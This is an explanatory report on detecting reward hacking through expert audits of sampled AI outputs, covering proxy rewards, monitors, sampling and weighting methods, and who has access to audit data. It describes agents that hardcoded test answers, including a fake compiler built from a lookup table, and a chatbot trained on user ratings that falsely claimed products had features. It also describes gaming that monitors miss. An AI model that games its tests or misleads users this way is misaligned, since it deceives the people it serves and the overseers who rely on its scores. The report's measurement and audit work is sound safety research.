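# Expert audits of sampled AI outputs as a check for reward gaming

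## What is an expert audit, and what does it check that the reward did not?

In an expert audit, people qualified in a subject, such as doctors, programmers, lawyers or journalists, grade a sample of an AI model's outputs. An audit can measure accuracy, and it can also help show whether the model has learned to score well without doing the work. This report covers the second use.

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces many responses, each response receives a score, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This score, called the proxy reward, may be the number of tests a program passes, a user's rating, or a grade from an automated judge, which is a second language model instructed to grade the first. Developers also use such scores to pick the best of several finished outputs. The true objective is what the developer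 or user wanted, such as a program that works or advice that is true. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), training has no direct access to the true objective, so it uses an approximation that people wrote by hand or inferred from human feedback.

Reward gaming, which most researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without serving the true objective, and that training or selection favoured because it raised the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which a proxy is hackable if a model could change in a way that earns more on the proxy and less on the true reward. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, a robot that switches from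 cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises its reward from zero to one, while the value to the owner falls from two to one. Skalse and colleagues also proved that, if every possible way of behaving is allowed, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two gives everything the same score. The proof shows what could happen, but how often training finds the bad behaviour is an empirical question.

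### Two cases

In the coding case, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents (AI systems that write, run and revise programs over many steps) 30 programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and a set of visible tests. A second, hidden set of tests added no requirements and only combined features that the visible tests checked one at a time. One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looks up its input and returns the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around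 the agent selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

For text, the proxy is often somebody's satisfaction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. Another language model played the customers and rated each conversation as soon as it ended. The ratings rose during training, but the real value of the resulting purchases fell below zero, on a scale where a purchase that fails the customer's requirement counts as minus one. In one conversation, the customer needed a screen with 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot said that two of the products had it when neither did. A confident tone probably helps such answers get higher ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier findings that people overestimate how factual assertive responses are and prefer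 responses that agree with them.

Current models differ widely in how often they game their tests. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from a tracker run by the AI security company Gray Swan, ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1% on the same tracker, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for it on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench. The rate seems to depend heavily on the test, and neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use.

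### Why deployed outputs have no answer key

The researchers could see the gaming because they had prepared hidden tests in one experiment and a full table of product features in the other. Developers rarely have an equivalent answer key for a deployed model. People ask it for a diagnosis or a contract clause because they do not have the answer themselves, and a developer with an easy, reliable way to check every output could have used that check as the reward in the first place. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write that when a model learns from an automated judge and its scores rise, it is hard to tell whether the responses got better or the model found something that the judge overrates.

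Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer's training records do not, in general, reveal reward gaming. Suppose an automatic checker accepts every correct response and perhaps some wrong ones. The record contains the prompts, the responses, the checker's verdicts and anything one can compute from these. The checker gives the same verdicts whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong, so training runs in the same way and leaves the same kind of record. An alarm based on that record alone would therefore go off just as often in either case. Only information about correctness from outside the checker can distinguish the two cases. Moya and colleagues call one piece of such information, the true label of one accepted response, an audit.

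Moya and colleagues also ran an experiment with a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited about a quarter of the accepted responses and used the resulting labels to correct the training, correctness reached 95.2%. The labels in this experiment were always right, but experts can make mistakes, and the researchers warn that wrong labels can weaken the correction.

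Developers can improve the tests instead. The graders in the coding benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026) hide the expected outputs from the agent and, on some tasks, generate new inputs at grading time, so a stored table of answers would be useless. These measures prevent particular exploits but don't make the tests complete, and adding more tests doesn't always help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the difference between visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

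### What an expert's grade is worth

An expert can apply knowledge that the checker lacks, as when the maintainers of a software project review code that has already passed its tests. But the expert's grades are partial evidence of the truth, because the expert reads only some outputs, has limited time, and often cannot test a claim. A lawyer can look up a citation, but a doctor who reads a summary of a consultation may never have seen the patient. An output's length and confident tone probably also influence experts.

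The evidence also comes late, because the audit takes place after the model has produced the output, often after somebody has acted on it, and the consequences may take longer still to appear. The shopping study illustrates how much ratings can change once people know the consequences. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people to talk to two versions of the chatbot. Those who used the version trained on immediate ratings gave it an average of 3.74 out of 5 at the end of the conversation. After the buyers among them learned whether the product met their requirements, the average fell to 2.65. These were ordinary participants, and an expert with the product table would have caught the false claim at once. But many expert judgements are closer to the shopper's first rating, because they are made before the outcome is known. A doctor who approves a treatment plan, for example, is predicting how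 the patient will do.

### A worked example

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and the proxy reward accepts 800. Experts grade the accepted outputs and reject 200, which leaves 600 good ones. The developer trains the model further on the same proxy, and the model produces another 1,000 outputs. For simplicity, assume that the experts make no errors and that everything the proxy rejects is bad.

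| | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the proxy | 800 | 900 |
| Of these, rejected by experts | 200 | 360 |
| Good outputs | 600 | 540 |
| Proxy–expert gap | 20 points | 36 points |

The proxy–expert gap is the share of outputs the proxy accepts minus the share the experts accept. It grew from 20 percentage points in the first round (80% minus 60%) to 36 in the second (90% minus 54%). A developer who watched only the proxy would see an improvement from 80% to 90%, even though the work got worse. An audit looks for this pattern, in which proxy acceptance rises while expert acceptance falls.

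The number of good outputs fell by 60 because the loss from a worse mix of accepted outputs exceeded the gain from accepting more of them. If one in four accepted outputs had still been bad, the 100 additional acceptances would have added 75 good outputs. But the bad share rose from 25% to 40%, which reduced the number of good outputs by 135 across the 900 accepted. Moya and colleagues derive the same balance in continuous form, where training produces reward gaming at the moment when the loss from the worsening mix exceeds the gain from wider acceptance. A model can therefore improve for a while under a flawed proxy and decline later.

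Real experts make two kinds of errors: misses, where they fail to flag a faulty output, and false alarms, where they flag a sound one. Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer clears. Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are truly faulty, which in the example is 40% in the first round and 46% in the second. All three can also be defined for gamed outputs instead of faulty ones. The numbers may then be quite different, since a reviewer may notice that a program fails without noticing why.

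These errors can reverse the result of an audit. In an invented example, reviewers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. In the first round, they correctly flag 160 of the 200 faulty outputs and wrongly flag 30 of the 600 sound ones, so the audit counts 610 outputs as good, close to the true 600. Further training also makes the faults harder to notice, and sensitivity drops to 50%. In the second round, the reviewers flag 180 of the 360 faulty outputs and 27 of the 540 sound ones, so the audit counts 693 as good. The audit therefore shows an increase of 83 good outputs, although the true number fell by 60.

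Another problem is that when few outputs are faulty, most of the ones reviewers flag can be sound. If only 8 of the 800 accepted outputs were faulty, the first-round reviewers would flag about 6 of them along with about 40 sound ones.

### A bad output, a gap, and gaming

A single bad grade, if the expert is right, shows that one output was bad, but it does not show reward gaming, because an honest mistake looks the same. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model that, before any training for user satisfaction, already claimed in 11.8% of cases that a product had a feature when its information showed the opposite. An expert who saw one such claim could not tell whether training had encouraged it. A flag from an automatic detector does not prove reward gaming either. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, separates a detector's flag from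 a final finding of reward hacking, because some flags turn out to reflect a lack of ability, a timeout or a badly formatted submission.

A gap between the proxy and the experts is stronger evidence because it covers many outputs, but it can also have innocent explanations. On the database task in *SpecBench*, one agent's program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The features worked alone but failed in combination. Zhao and colleagues count the gap as reward hacking but do not regard it as deliberate gaming. The definition used here depends on whether optimisation favoured the piecemeal design because it scored well, not on intent. A single measurement of the gap cannot establish this, because combining the features may have been too hard for the agent. A small gap would not prove the program correct either, because the hidden tests are also finite.

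Comparing the model before and after optimisation gives stronger evidence. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by a similar comparison, between a model and a baseline. Self-driving cars that block motorway on-ramps to raise the average speed count as hacking because the true result is worse than that of typical human driving. In the *Machine Bullshit* experiment, training for user satisfaction raised the rate of false claims from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked the feature, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the model had no information about the feature. From further measurements, Liang and colleagues concluded that the model's statements had become less dependent on what it knew, although it was not much more confused about the facts.

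It also helps to know which shortcut to look for. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in an automated judge, such as a bonus for responses that praise themselves. They dated the start of gaming to the step at which the biased score had diverged from the clean one and the shortcut had become common among high-scoring responses. No gaming appeared in two of their eight settings, so a flaw in the reward does not guarantee that a model will exploit it.

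Outside a laboratory, the gap can also widen because users have begun asking harder questions or the experts have become stricter. An auditor can rule out much of this by giving both versions of the model the same prompts and having the same experts grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them.

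## Who audits deployed outputs, and what are they allowed to see?

To measure a proxy–expert gap, an auditor needs two verdicts on the same outputs, one from the proxy reward and one from the experts. The company that trained the model has the proxy's scores. Outside researchers usually see only what any user of the product sees. A customer, such as a chain of clinics that has installed an AI tool, can see how its own staff use the tool and often what happened afterwards. The usual access looks like this, although a contract can change it:

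| | Developer | Outside researcher | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores used in training | Yes | No | No |
| Steps behind an output | Yes | Only what the product shows | Only what the product shows or logs |
| Real mix of requests | Yes, within privacy limits | No | For its own users |
| Consequences of an output | Rarely | No | Often |

### Developers that hire experts

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its clinicians use AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checks the patient's record while the clinician fills it in. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for advice that the clinician may open, and a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not, over nearly 40,000 visits.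 A group of 108 physicians selected by OpenAI reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about AI. They graded the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment on a five-point scale, where a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error.

Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the physicians graded the clinicians' notes and never saw the AI's messages, so these figures show whether the tool helped but not how often its advice was wrong.

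Comparing the physicians' ratings with AI Consult's signals comes closer to grading the tool. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the tool's last signal on the diagnosis was red, and in 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%. The signals were therefore informative for diagnosis and treatment, but the physicians still saw a meaningful error in a third of the treatments that the tool had passed. For the choice of tests, the colour made no clear difference. Some of these errors are debatable, since two physicians often disagreed about the same visit.

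Penda also turned the tool's rating into a target for its staff. It tracked the share of each clinician's visits that ended with a red signal, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others, for whom the tool ran silently. Korom and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-4.1, grade the visits using the physicians' instructions. Its grades showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, while the physicians' grades showed 12.7% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it, because the clinicians had been writing notes that a language model checked. The gap could also come from frequent disagreement among the physicians, which adds random grading errors to both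 groups and makes any real difference look smaller.

The physicians may have overrated the benefit as well. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490. If a clinician asked a question but did not write it down, it looks like an omission. The largest improvement, 32%, was in taking the history, where unrecorded questions matter most. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, and only about 40% of patients answered.

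OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a much larger review of the company's own chatbot, in which more than 260 physicians have assessed over 700,000 responses to health questions for qualities such as accuracy, clarity and caution. OpenAI calls these "example" responses that reflect real use, which does not necessarily mean it drew them at random from users' conversations. In a separate comparison, physicians with unlimited time and internet access but no AI answered representative health questions. Other physicians rated 3,500 answers from people and models, and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant, which free ChatGPT accounts use, above those written by physicians. This ranking does not give an error rate, because a higher-rated answer can still be wrong.

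OpenAI turns the physicians' comments into rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading later answers. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* also mentions dedicated training for the models behind health conversations. If a developer trains or selects a model on such rubrics, the physicians' past judgements become part of the proxy reward. The model may meet the written criteria but fail in ways they don't cover. Physicians who grade new answers without the rubric would have a better chance of noticing those failures.

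OpenAI uses automatic monitors to track real conversations. It reports that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it gives no starting rate, so the share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. The monitors may also have become worse at detecting a newer model's errors, as the reviewers did in the worked example above. Physicians could check this by grading a random sample of the responses the monitors cleared.

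### Outsiders who write their own questions

Researchers outside the company can ask a public chatbot whatever they like, so they can choose questions with known answers and prepare an answer key.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) audited AI models' answers about US elections in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. They work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen were ordinary voters' questions on topics such as postal voting and identity documents, and the researchers had compiled full answers to these from official sources. A language model compared each response with the prepared answer and marked possible errors, and seven analysts then decided the grade. The other five were leading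 questions built on false or disputed claims. A language model graded the 600 answers to these, and analysts checked 5% of them, or about 30.

Of the answers to ordinary questions in English, 29% were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. Most of these had the central fact right but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. Outdated and inaccurate answers made up 12% of the total. In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. On the leading questions, all six models refuted the false claims at high rates. The researchers had asked current and former election officials for advice on the questions, but the institute's own analysts graded the answers. Their grading was closer to marking against a key than to an experienced official's judgement. A language model had also pointed out the likely errors first, so the analysts may have looked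 less closely at the rest.

De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once, but a model can answer the same question differently the next day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its fact checkers and data scientists graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions, but some presented old figures as current or applied one UK nation's rules to all four. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the project, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Several of them gave the correct year for England's last major football trophy, 2025, on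 some days and 2022 on others, so the result of an audit that asked only once would have depended on the day.

News summaries leave more to the grader's judgement. In a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked each answer's accuracy and sourcing, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it gave enough context. The EBU (2025) reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major errors of accuracy. Including minor issues, 81% of the 2,709 answers analysed had some issue, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. The journalists knew the subject well, but their employers have a stake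 in how chatbots use and credit news, which may have made the journalists strict about sourcing.

In medicine, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published an audit in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), they asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five fields: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the 250 responses and found 49.6% of them problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly. Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* explains that the researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misleading advice. They collected the answers in February 2025, fourteen months before publication. The audit therefore shows how older models answered such questions, and the rate for ordinary health questions was probably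 lower.

The rates of 29%, 45% and 49.6% do not show which subjects are hardest, because the election audit counted an answer against the model if it left out a useful deadline, the broadcasters' headline figure covered only significant issues, and the medical questions were deliberately hard. The graders can also differ. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the company Forum AI graded news answers with its own AI model, which experts helped build. That study was therefore not an expert audit in the sense used here.

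### Customers who check their own deployment

Before the large study, Penda's own quality team audited an earlier version of AI Consult. The team reviewed 100 random cases, looking at the clinician's notes before the AI's response, the response, and the notes afterwards. Unlike the 108 physicians in the later study, the team graded the AI's output directly, from 1 for actively harmful to 5 for outstanding. It found no unsafe responses. It gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not grade one case because the notes had too little detail.

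This is good evidence that harmful advice was not common, but the sample was small. If 3% of all responses had been harmful, a random sample of 99 would have about a one in twenty chance of containing none. Penda's clinics record more than 1,000 visits a day and clinicians used the early tool in about 60% of them, so a 3% rate would mean roughly 18 harmful responses a day. The team was also grading its own organisation's product.

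A customer knows things that other auditors do not. Penda's graders could ask whether advice suited the local clinics, where some tests and drugs are unavailable. A physician abroad might approve advice to order a test that the clinic cannot perform. Penda also learned about some of the consequences, because any staff member can report a safety concern, though these reports cover only harm that somebody noticed. During the later study, which lasted about ten weeks, staff filed 12 reports, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool. Reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had created a new risk. In three cases, it had failed to suggest a safer alternative, and one of these involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

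Penda chose a model trained by OpenAI and wrote the instructions for it. A customer in this position can find bad advice and change the instructions or the supplier, but it cannot tell whether the model gives that advice because training rewarded it.

### Why an error rate is not a gap

Outsiders have the same difficulty, because a published error rate doesn't show how the training reward would have scored the same answers. In the *BMJ Open* audit, experts accepted 50.4% of the answers, but nobody outside the companies knows how many the training rewards would have scored as acceptable. If a reward would have accepted 95%, the proxy–expert gap would be about 45 points, and further training on that reward could make the advice worse. If it would have accepted only the answers the experts accepted, the gap would be zero, and the problem would be that training had not yet removed answers the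 reward already scored as bad.

Outsiders can ask ordinary users to rate the answers, then compare those ratings, as a substitute for the training reward, with the experts' grades. The comparison is relevant to reward gaming only if the developer trained the model on something similar to user ratings, which outsiders often cannot confirm.

Even an auditor with the right data may not compare user feedback with expert judgement. Penda's clinicians could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each AI response. They rated 12.5% of responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. If some of the 108 physicians had graded the same responses, Korom and colleagues could have treated the clicks as a proxy reward and measured how far they differed from the physicians' grades.

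Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received a medicine that physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care outside Penda than patients who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). The researchers think patients were judging their care by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If Penda rewarded an AI model for keeping patients, the model could learn to recommend unnecessary drugs.

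Most outsiders also cannot compare a model before and after optimisation. They can compare two public releases, but the releases may differ in much more than the reward. Sometimes they do not know which model they are testing. In another trial, Full Fact sampled three Gemini models through the API, which lets software query a model directly, because it could not tell which version people were using in the app. De la Fuente and colleagues also used APIs for five of their six models. They warn that a consumer app may have instructions and election safeguards that the API lacks, so voters may see different answers.

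The trajectory, the full record of the steps behind an output, would often show how an error came about. Outsiders can occasionally work this out without it. On 4 August, Gemini gave Full Fact a figure of 12,210 for the migrants who had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. The fact checkers worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August and subtracted July's arrivals, but not those of 1 August. This looks like an accidental error. The fake compiler in *SpecBench* would have been harder to recognise from outside. It gave correct results for nearly all the programs in its table, so an auditor who saw only those results would have had little reason to open the code.

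To turn a test result into a rate of harm, an auditor needs to know the real mix of requests. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. The tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. If it did equally badly on real emergencies, and these made up 1% of conversations, it would underestimate the urgency in about 0.5% of all conversations. If they made up 10%, it would do so in about 5%. That difference would affect many people, since Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* cites OpenAI's own figure of about 40 million daily users. OpenAI can estimate the share of emergencies from its user data. For *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), it used anonymised data to calculate that seven in ten health conversations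 in the US take place outside clinic hours.

### Privacy

An auditor who reads real conversations may learn about a stranger's illness, debts or marriage. Penda dealt with this by asking for consent and removing identifying details. Patients had agreed to the research use of their data in 40,745 of 52,409 eligible visits (78%), and Korom and colleagues left out the rest, so their sample could represent only patients who agreed. If people with sensitive complaints refuse more often, an audit will contain too few of those cases, even if it selects visits at random.

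Penda's data team also removed names, birth dates, phone numbers and exact locations. It found possible identifiers in only about 5 of every 10,000 free-text notes, partly because Penda trains its clinicians to leave them out. Chatbot users have no such training and mention relatives, employers and places. Auditors may need some of those details to judge whether the advice was right.

Automatic monitors reduce the number of conversations that people have to read, but someone still needs to check the monitors' results. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that OpenAI encrypts ChatGPT conversations in storage and in transit. Encryption protects the conversations from thieves, but the company's own rules determine which employees or hired experts may open them.

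### Who decides what to publish

Outsiders cannot repeat an audit of private conversations, so they depend on what the company releases. OpenAI funded the Penda study and took part in the analysis and writing. The published paper still includes results that weaken its case, such as low agreement between physicians and no clear benefit for patients. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's health answers is much more selective. It gives favourable comparisons and a relative improvement, but no error rate measured by physicians. Readers also cannot know whether a company ran other audits and did not publish the results.

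An auditor with both access and independence could solve much of this, but people disagree about whether that auditor should work inside or outside the company. Full Fact cites and agrees with the chief executive of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC that independent auditors should have access to AI companies' systems and should not be embedded in the companies. An outside auditor can publish bad news more easily but may see less.

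In audits for reward gaming, the terms of access probably matter more than where the auditor works. The auditor would need to draw the sample without the company's help, obtain the training reward's score for each output, have experts grade the outputs without seeing that score, and publish the result without asking permission. An audit of procedures requires none of this, because an inspector can confirm that a company has a review programme, trains its reviewers and keeps records without grading any outputs. Such an audit may reveal carelessness, but a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still train on a reward that gives bad work high scores.

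## How are the outputs to be audited chosen?

A deployed model may produce millions of outputs in a week, but a panel of experts can read only a few hundred. How the auditor chooses those few hundred determines whether the audit can measure how common reward gaming is or will mainly find examples of it.

The auditor first defines the full set of outputs that the result should describe, such as every answer a chatbot gave in September, and decides whether to include outputs that the proxy reward rejected. An automatic checker may reject good work, and the auditor can discover this only if experts read some of the rejected outputs. Rejected outputs can also contain failed attempts at gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents programming problems along with files of tests. Anthropic's agent Claude Code sometimes wrote the answers to a few tests directly into its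 program and still failed others. An audit of only the passing programs would have missed these attempts.

### Random samples

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. The auditor numbers the outputs, has a computer draw 400 of the numbers, and sends those outputs to the experts without the proxy's scores. If the experts find 20 gamed outputs among the 400, the estimate for the whole set is 5%. Another draw would have given a slightly different figure, but the method isn't biased toward high or low estimates. If the auditor has the proxy's verdict on each sampled output, the auditor can also use the sample to estimate the proxy–expert gap.

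With random sampling, the auditor does not need to know in advance what the gaming looks like, because an unknown shortcut is as likely to be sampled as an equally common known one. However, experts spend most of their time on sound outputs, and detecting rare gaming requires a large sample. If one output in a thousand is gamed, a sample of 400 will probably contain no gamed outputs.

### Stratified samples

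In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the outputs into groups, called strata, by something known about every output before grading, such as its subject, its language, or whether an automatic monitor flagged it. The auditor draws a random sample from each group, and the experts' grades give a separate rate for each. This lets the auditor include enough cases from small groups that matter. If 1% of a chatbot's conversations involve medical emergencies, a simple random sample of 400 will contain about four, but a stratified sample can include 100.

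The auditor gets a rate for the whole set by multiplying each group's audited rate by that group's share of all outputs and adding the results. In the election audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, for example, 71% of answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete in English and 55% in Spanish. The researchers asked equally many questions in each language, so a plain average would be 63%. If 90% of voters' questions were in English, the weighted rate would be 0.9 × 71% + 0.1 × 55%, or about 69%.

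The mix can matter even more when the groups differ widely. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) had seven AI agents build prediction models from tables of artificial data. Each of the three tasks contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on hidden data. Two automated judges classified an average of 57.1% of the 1,258 runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on a task where the same invented customers or devices appeared in the training data and the test, so an agent could look up much of the answer. It was 72.5% on a task where the test contained near-copies of training rows, and 16.3% on a task where the labels were random, so no model could legitimately predict them.

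Each task made up about a third of the runs. Without the coin-flip task, the overall rate would have been 77.5%. There is no correct mix of artificial tasks, but for a deployed model, each type of task should be weighted by its share of real requests.

### A worked example with a monitor

Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs and a monitor flags 5% of them as possible gaming. The auditor draws 200 flagged and 200 unflagged outputs at random. Experts find gaming in 60% of the flagged ones and 2% of the unflagged ones. This example assumes the experts grade perfectly, since correcting for their mistakes would require knowing how often they make them.

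| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Audited | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Gamed, among those audited | 120 (60%) | 4 (2%) | 124 (31%) |
| Gamed, estimated for all outputs | 3,000 | 1,900 | 4,900 (4.9%) |

Pooling the 400 grades gives a rate of 31%, more than six times too high, because flagged outputs make up half of the sample but only 5% of the full set. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the full set gives 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.9%.

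The auditor can get the same answer by weighting the outputs one at a time. Each flagged output had a 1 in 25 chance of being selected (200 out of 5,000), so each one in the sample stands for 25. Each unflagged output had a 1 in 475 chance, so each one in the sample stands for 475. The 120 gamed outputs in the flagged sample therefore stand for 3,000, and the 4 in the unflagged sample stand for 1,900.

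Moya and colleagues use this kind of weighting to estimate, from partial audits, how a developer should correct a model's training. They divide the contribution of each error they find by the chance that the audit would select it. An error with a 1 in 25 chance of selection counts as 25 if the auditor draws it and as zero otherwise, so it counts once on average. The auditor must know these chances, and none may be zero, because no weight can make up for a group of outputs that the auditor never draws from.

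In the example, the monitor did not flag 1,900 of the 4,900 gamed outputs, or about 39%. The monitor is still informative, since a flagged output is 30 times as likely to be gamed as an unflagged one. But the unflagged group is 19 times as large as the flagged group, so even a low rate of gaming there means many gamed outputs.

The estimate is also least certain in this group, because the figure of 1,900 depends on just four gamed outputs. If the experts had found two, the overall rate would have been 4.0%, and with six it would have been 5.9%. Two more or fewer gamed outputs in the flagged sample would have changed the overall rate by only 0.05 percentage points. An auditor who mainly wants the overall rate should therefore use more of the 400 grades on unflagged outputs.

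### Targeted samples

A targeted sample consists of outputs chosen because they seem suspicious or important, for example because a monitor flagged them, a user complained about them or they scored unusually high. This is an efficient way to collect examples of gaming. In the worked example, 200 flagged outputs contained 120 gamed ones, while 200 drawn at random from the full set would contain about 10. Auditing a random sample of the flagged outputs also shows how often the flag is right.

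An auditor cannot estimate the total amount of gaming from a targeted sample. If the auditor had read only flagged outputs and treated the rest as clean, the estimate would have been 3% instead of 4.9%.

The error can also hide a change for the worse. Suppose that, after further training, the monitor flags only 2% of the next 100,000 outputs. As before, 60% of the flagged outputs are gamed, but the rate among the unflagged ones has risen from 2% to 5%. The number of gamed outputs in the flagged group falls from 3,000 to 1,200, which looks like a 60% improvement, but the total rises from 4,900 to 6,100. This could happen if the model learned kinds of gaming that the monitor does not detect.

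In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues treated most unflagged work as clean. They tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, all running 2025 models, on 154 hard programming problems. The agents could read and edit the test files. To detect cheating, the researchers used hidden tests, a check for changes to the test files, and language models that read the submitted code. People then reviewed the suspicious cases, which covered 27 problems. The researchers assumed that solutions the automated judges had called legitimate were free of reward hacking, so they describe their reward hacking rates as a lower bound.

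Gabor and colleagues found that, on the 145 problems whose tests accepted every valid answer, Codex had written test answers into its program in 0.7% of cases, Claude Code in 2.1% and Gemini in none. Codex's 0.7% is one solution, so a single missed case would have doubled it. They spot-checked some unflagged solutions and thought it unlikely that many cheating programs had passed every test without the judges flagging them. That is plausible for short contest programs. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged solutions, and reporting how many were cheating, would have allowed them to estimate the number missed.

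The same assumption affects how accurate the detectors appear. As far as Gabor and colleagues know, GPT-5 missed no reward hacking when it judged programs for those 145 problems. But they could learn of a miss only if another detector or a spot check caught the same program. If a reward-hacking program got past GPT-5, the other detectors and the spot checks, it would be counted as clean, and GPT-5's verdict would be counted as correct.

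Disagreement between judges is another common reason to pick an output. The two judges in *BAITBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs. Prasad and colleagues also collected 31 human labels in a blind review, mainly on difficult runs, especially those where the judges disagreed. Excluding unclear cases, each judge matched the human label on 19 of 25 runs (76%). They say that this is not an unbiased estimate of the judges' accuracy. The judges probably do better on ordinary runs than on ones picked for difficulty.

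Auditing disagreements also changes the mix of tasks in the sample. The coin-flip task accounted for a third of the runs but 57 of the 81 disagreements, so a sample of disagreements would mostly test the judges on that task.

The judges disagreed on only two of the 25 clear cases. They agreed on the other 23, but the human label contradicted both of them on five of those. This shows that two judges can make the same mistake, which people would miss if they reviewed only disagreements. The error rate of 5 out of 23, or 22%, can't be applied to all the runs where the judges agreed, because the 23 were not a random draw from those runs. The weighting rule needs random selection within each group. Prasad and colleagues could have estimated the judges' accuracy by drawing one random sample from the agreements and another from the disagreements, then weighting the results by 93.6% and 6.4%.

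### Following a shortcut through training

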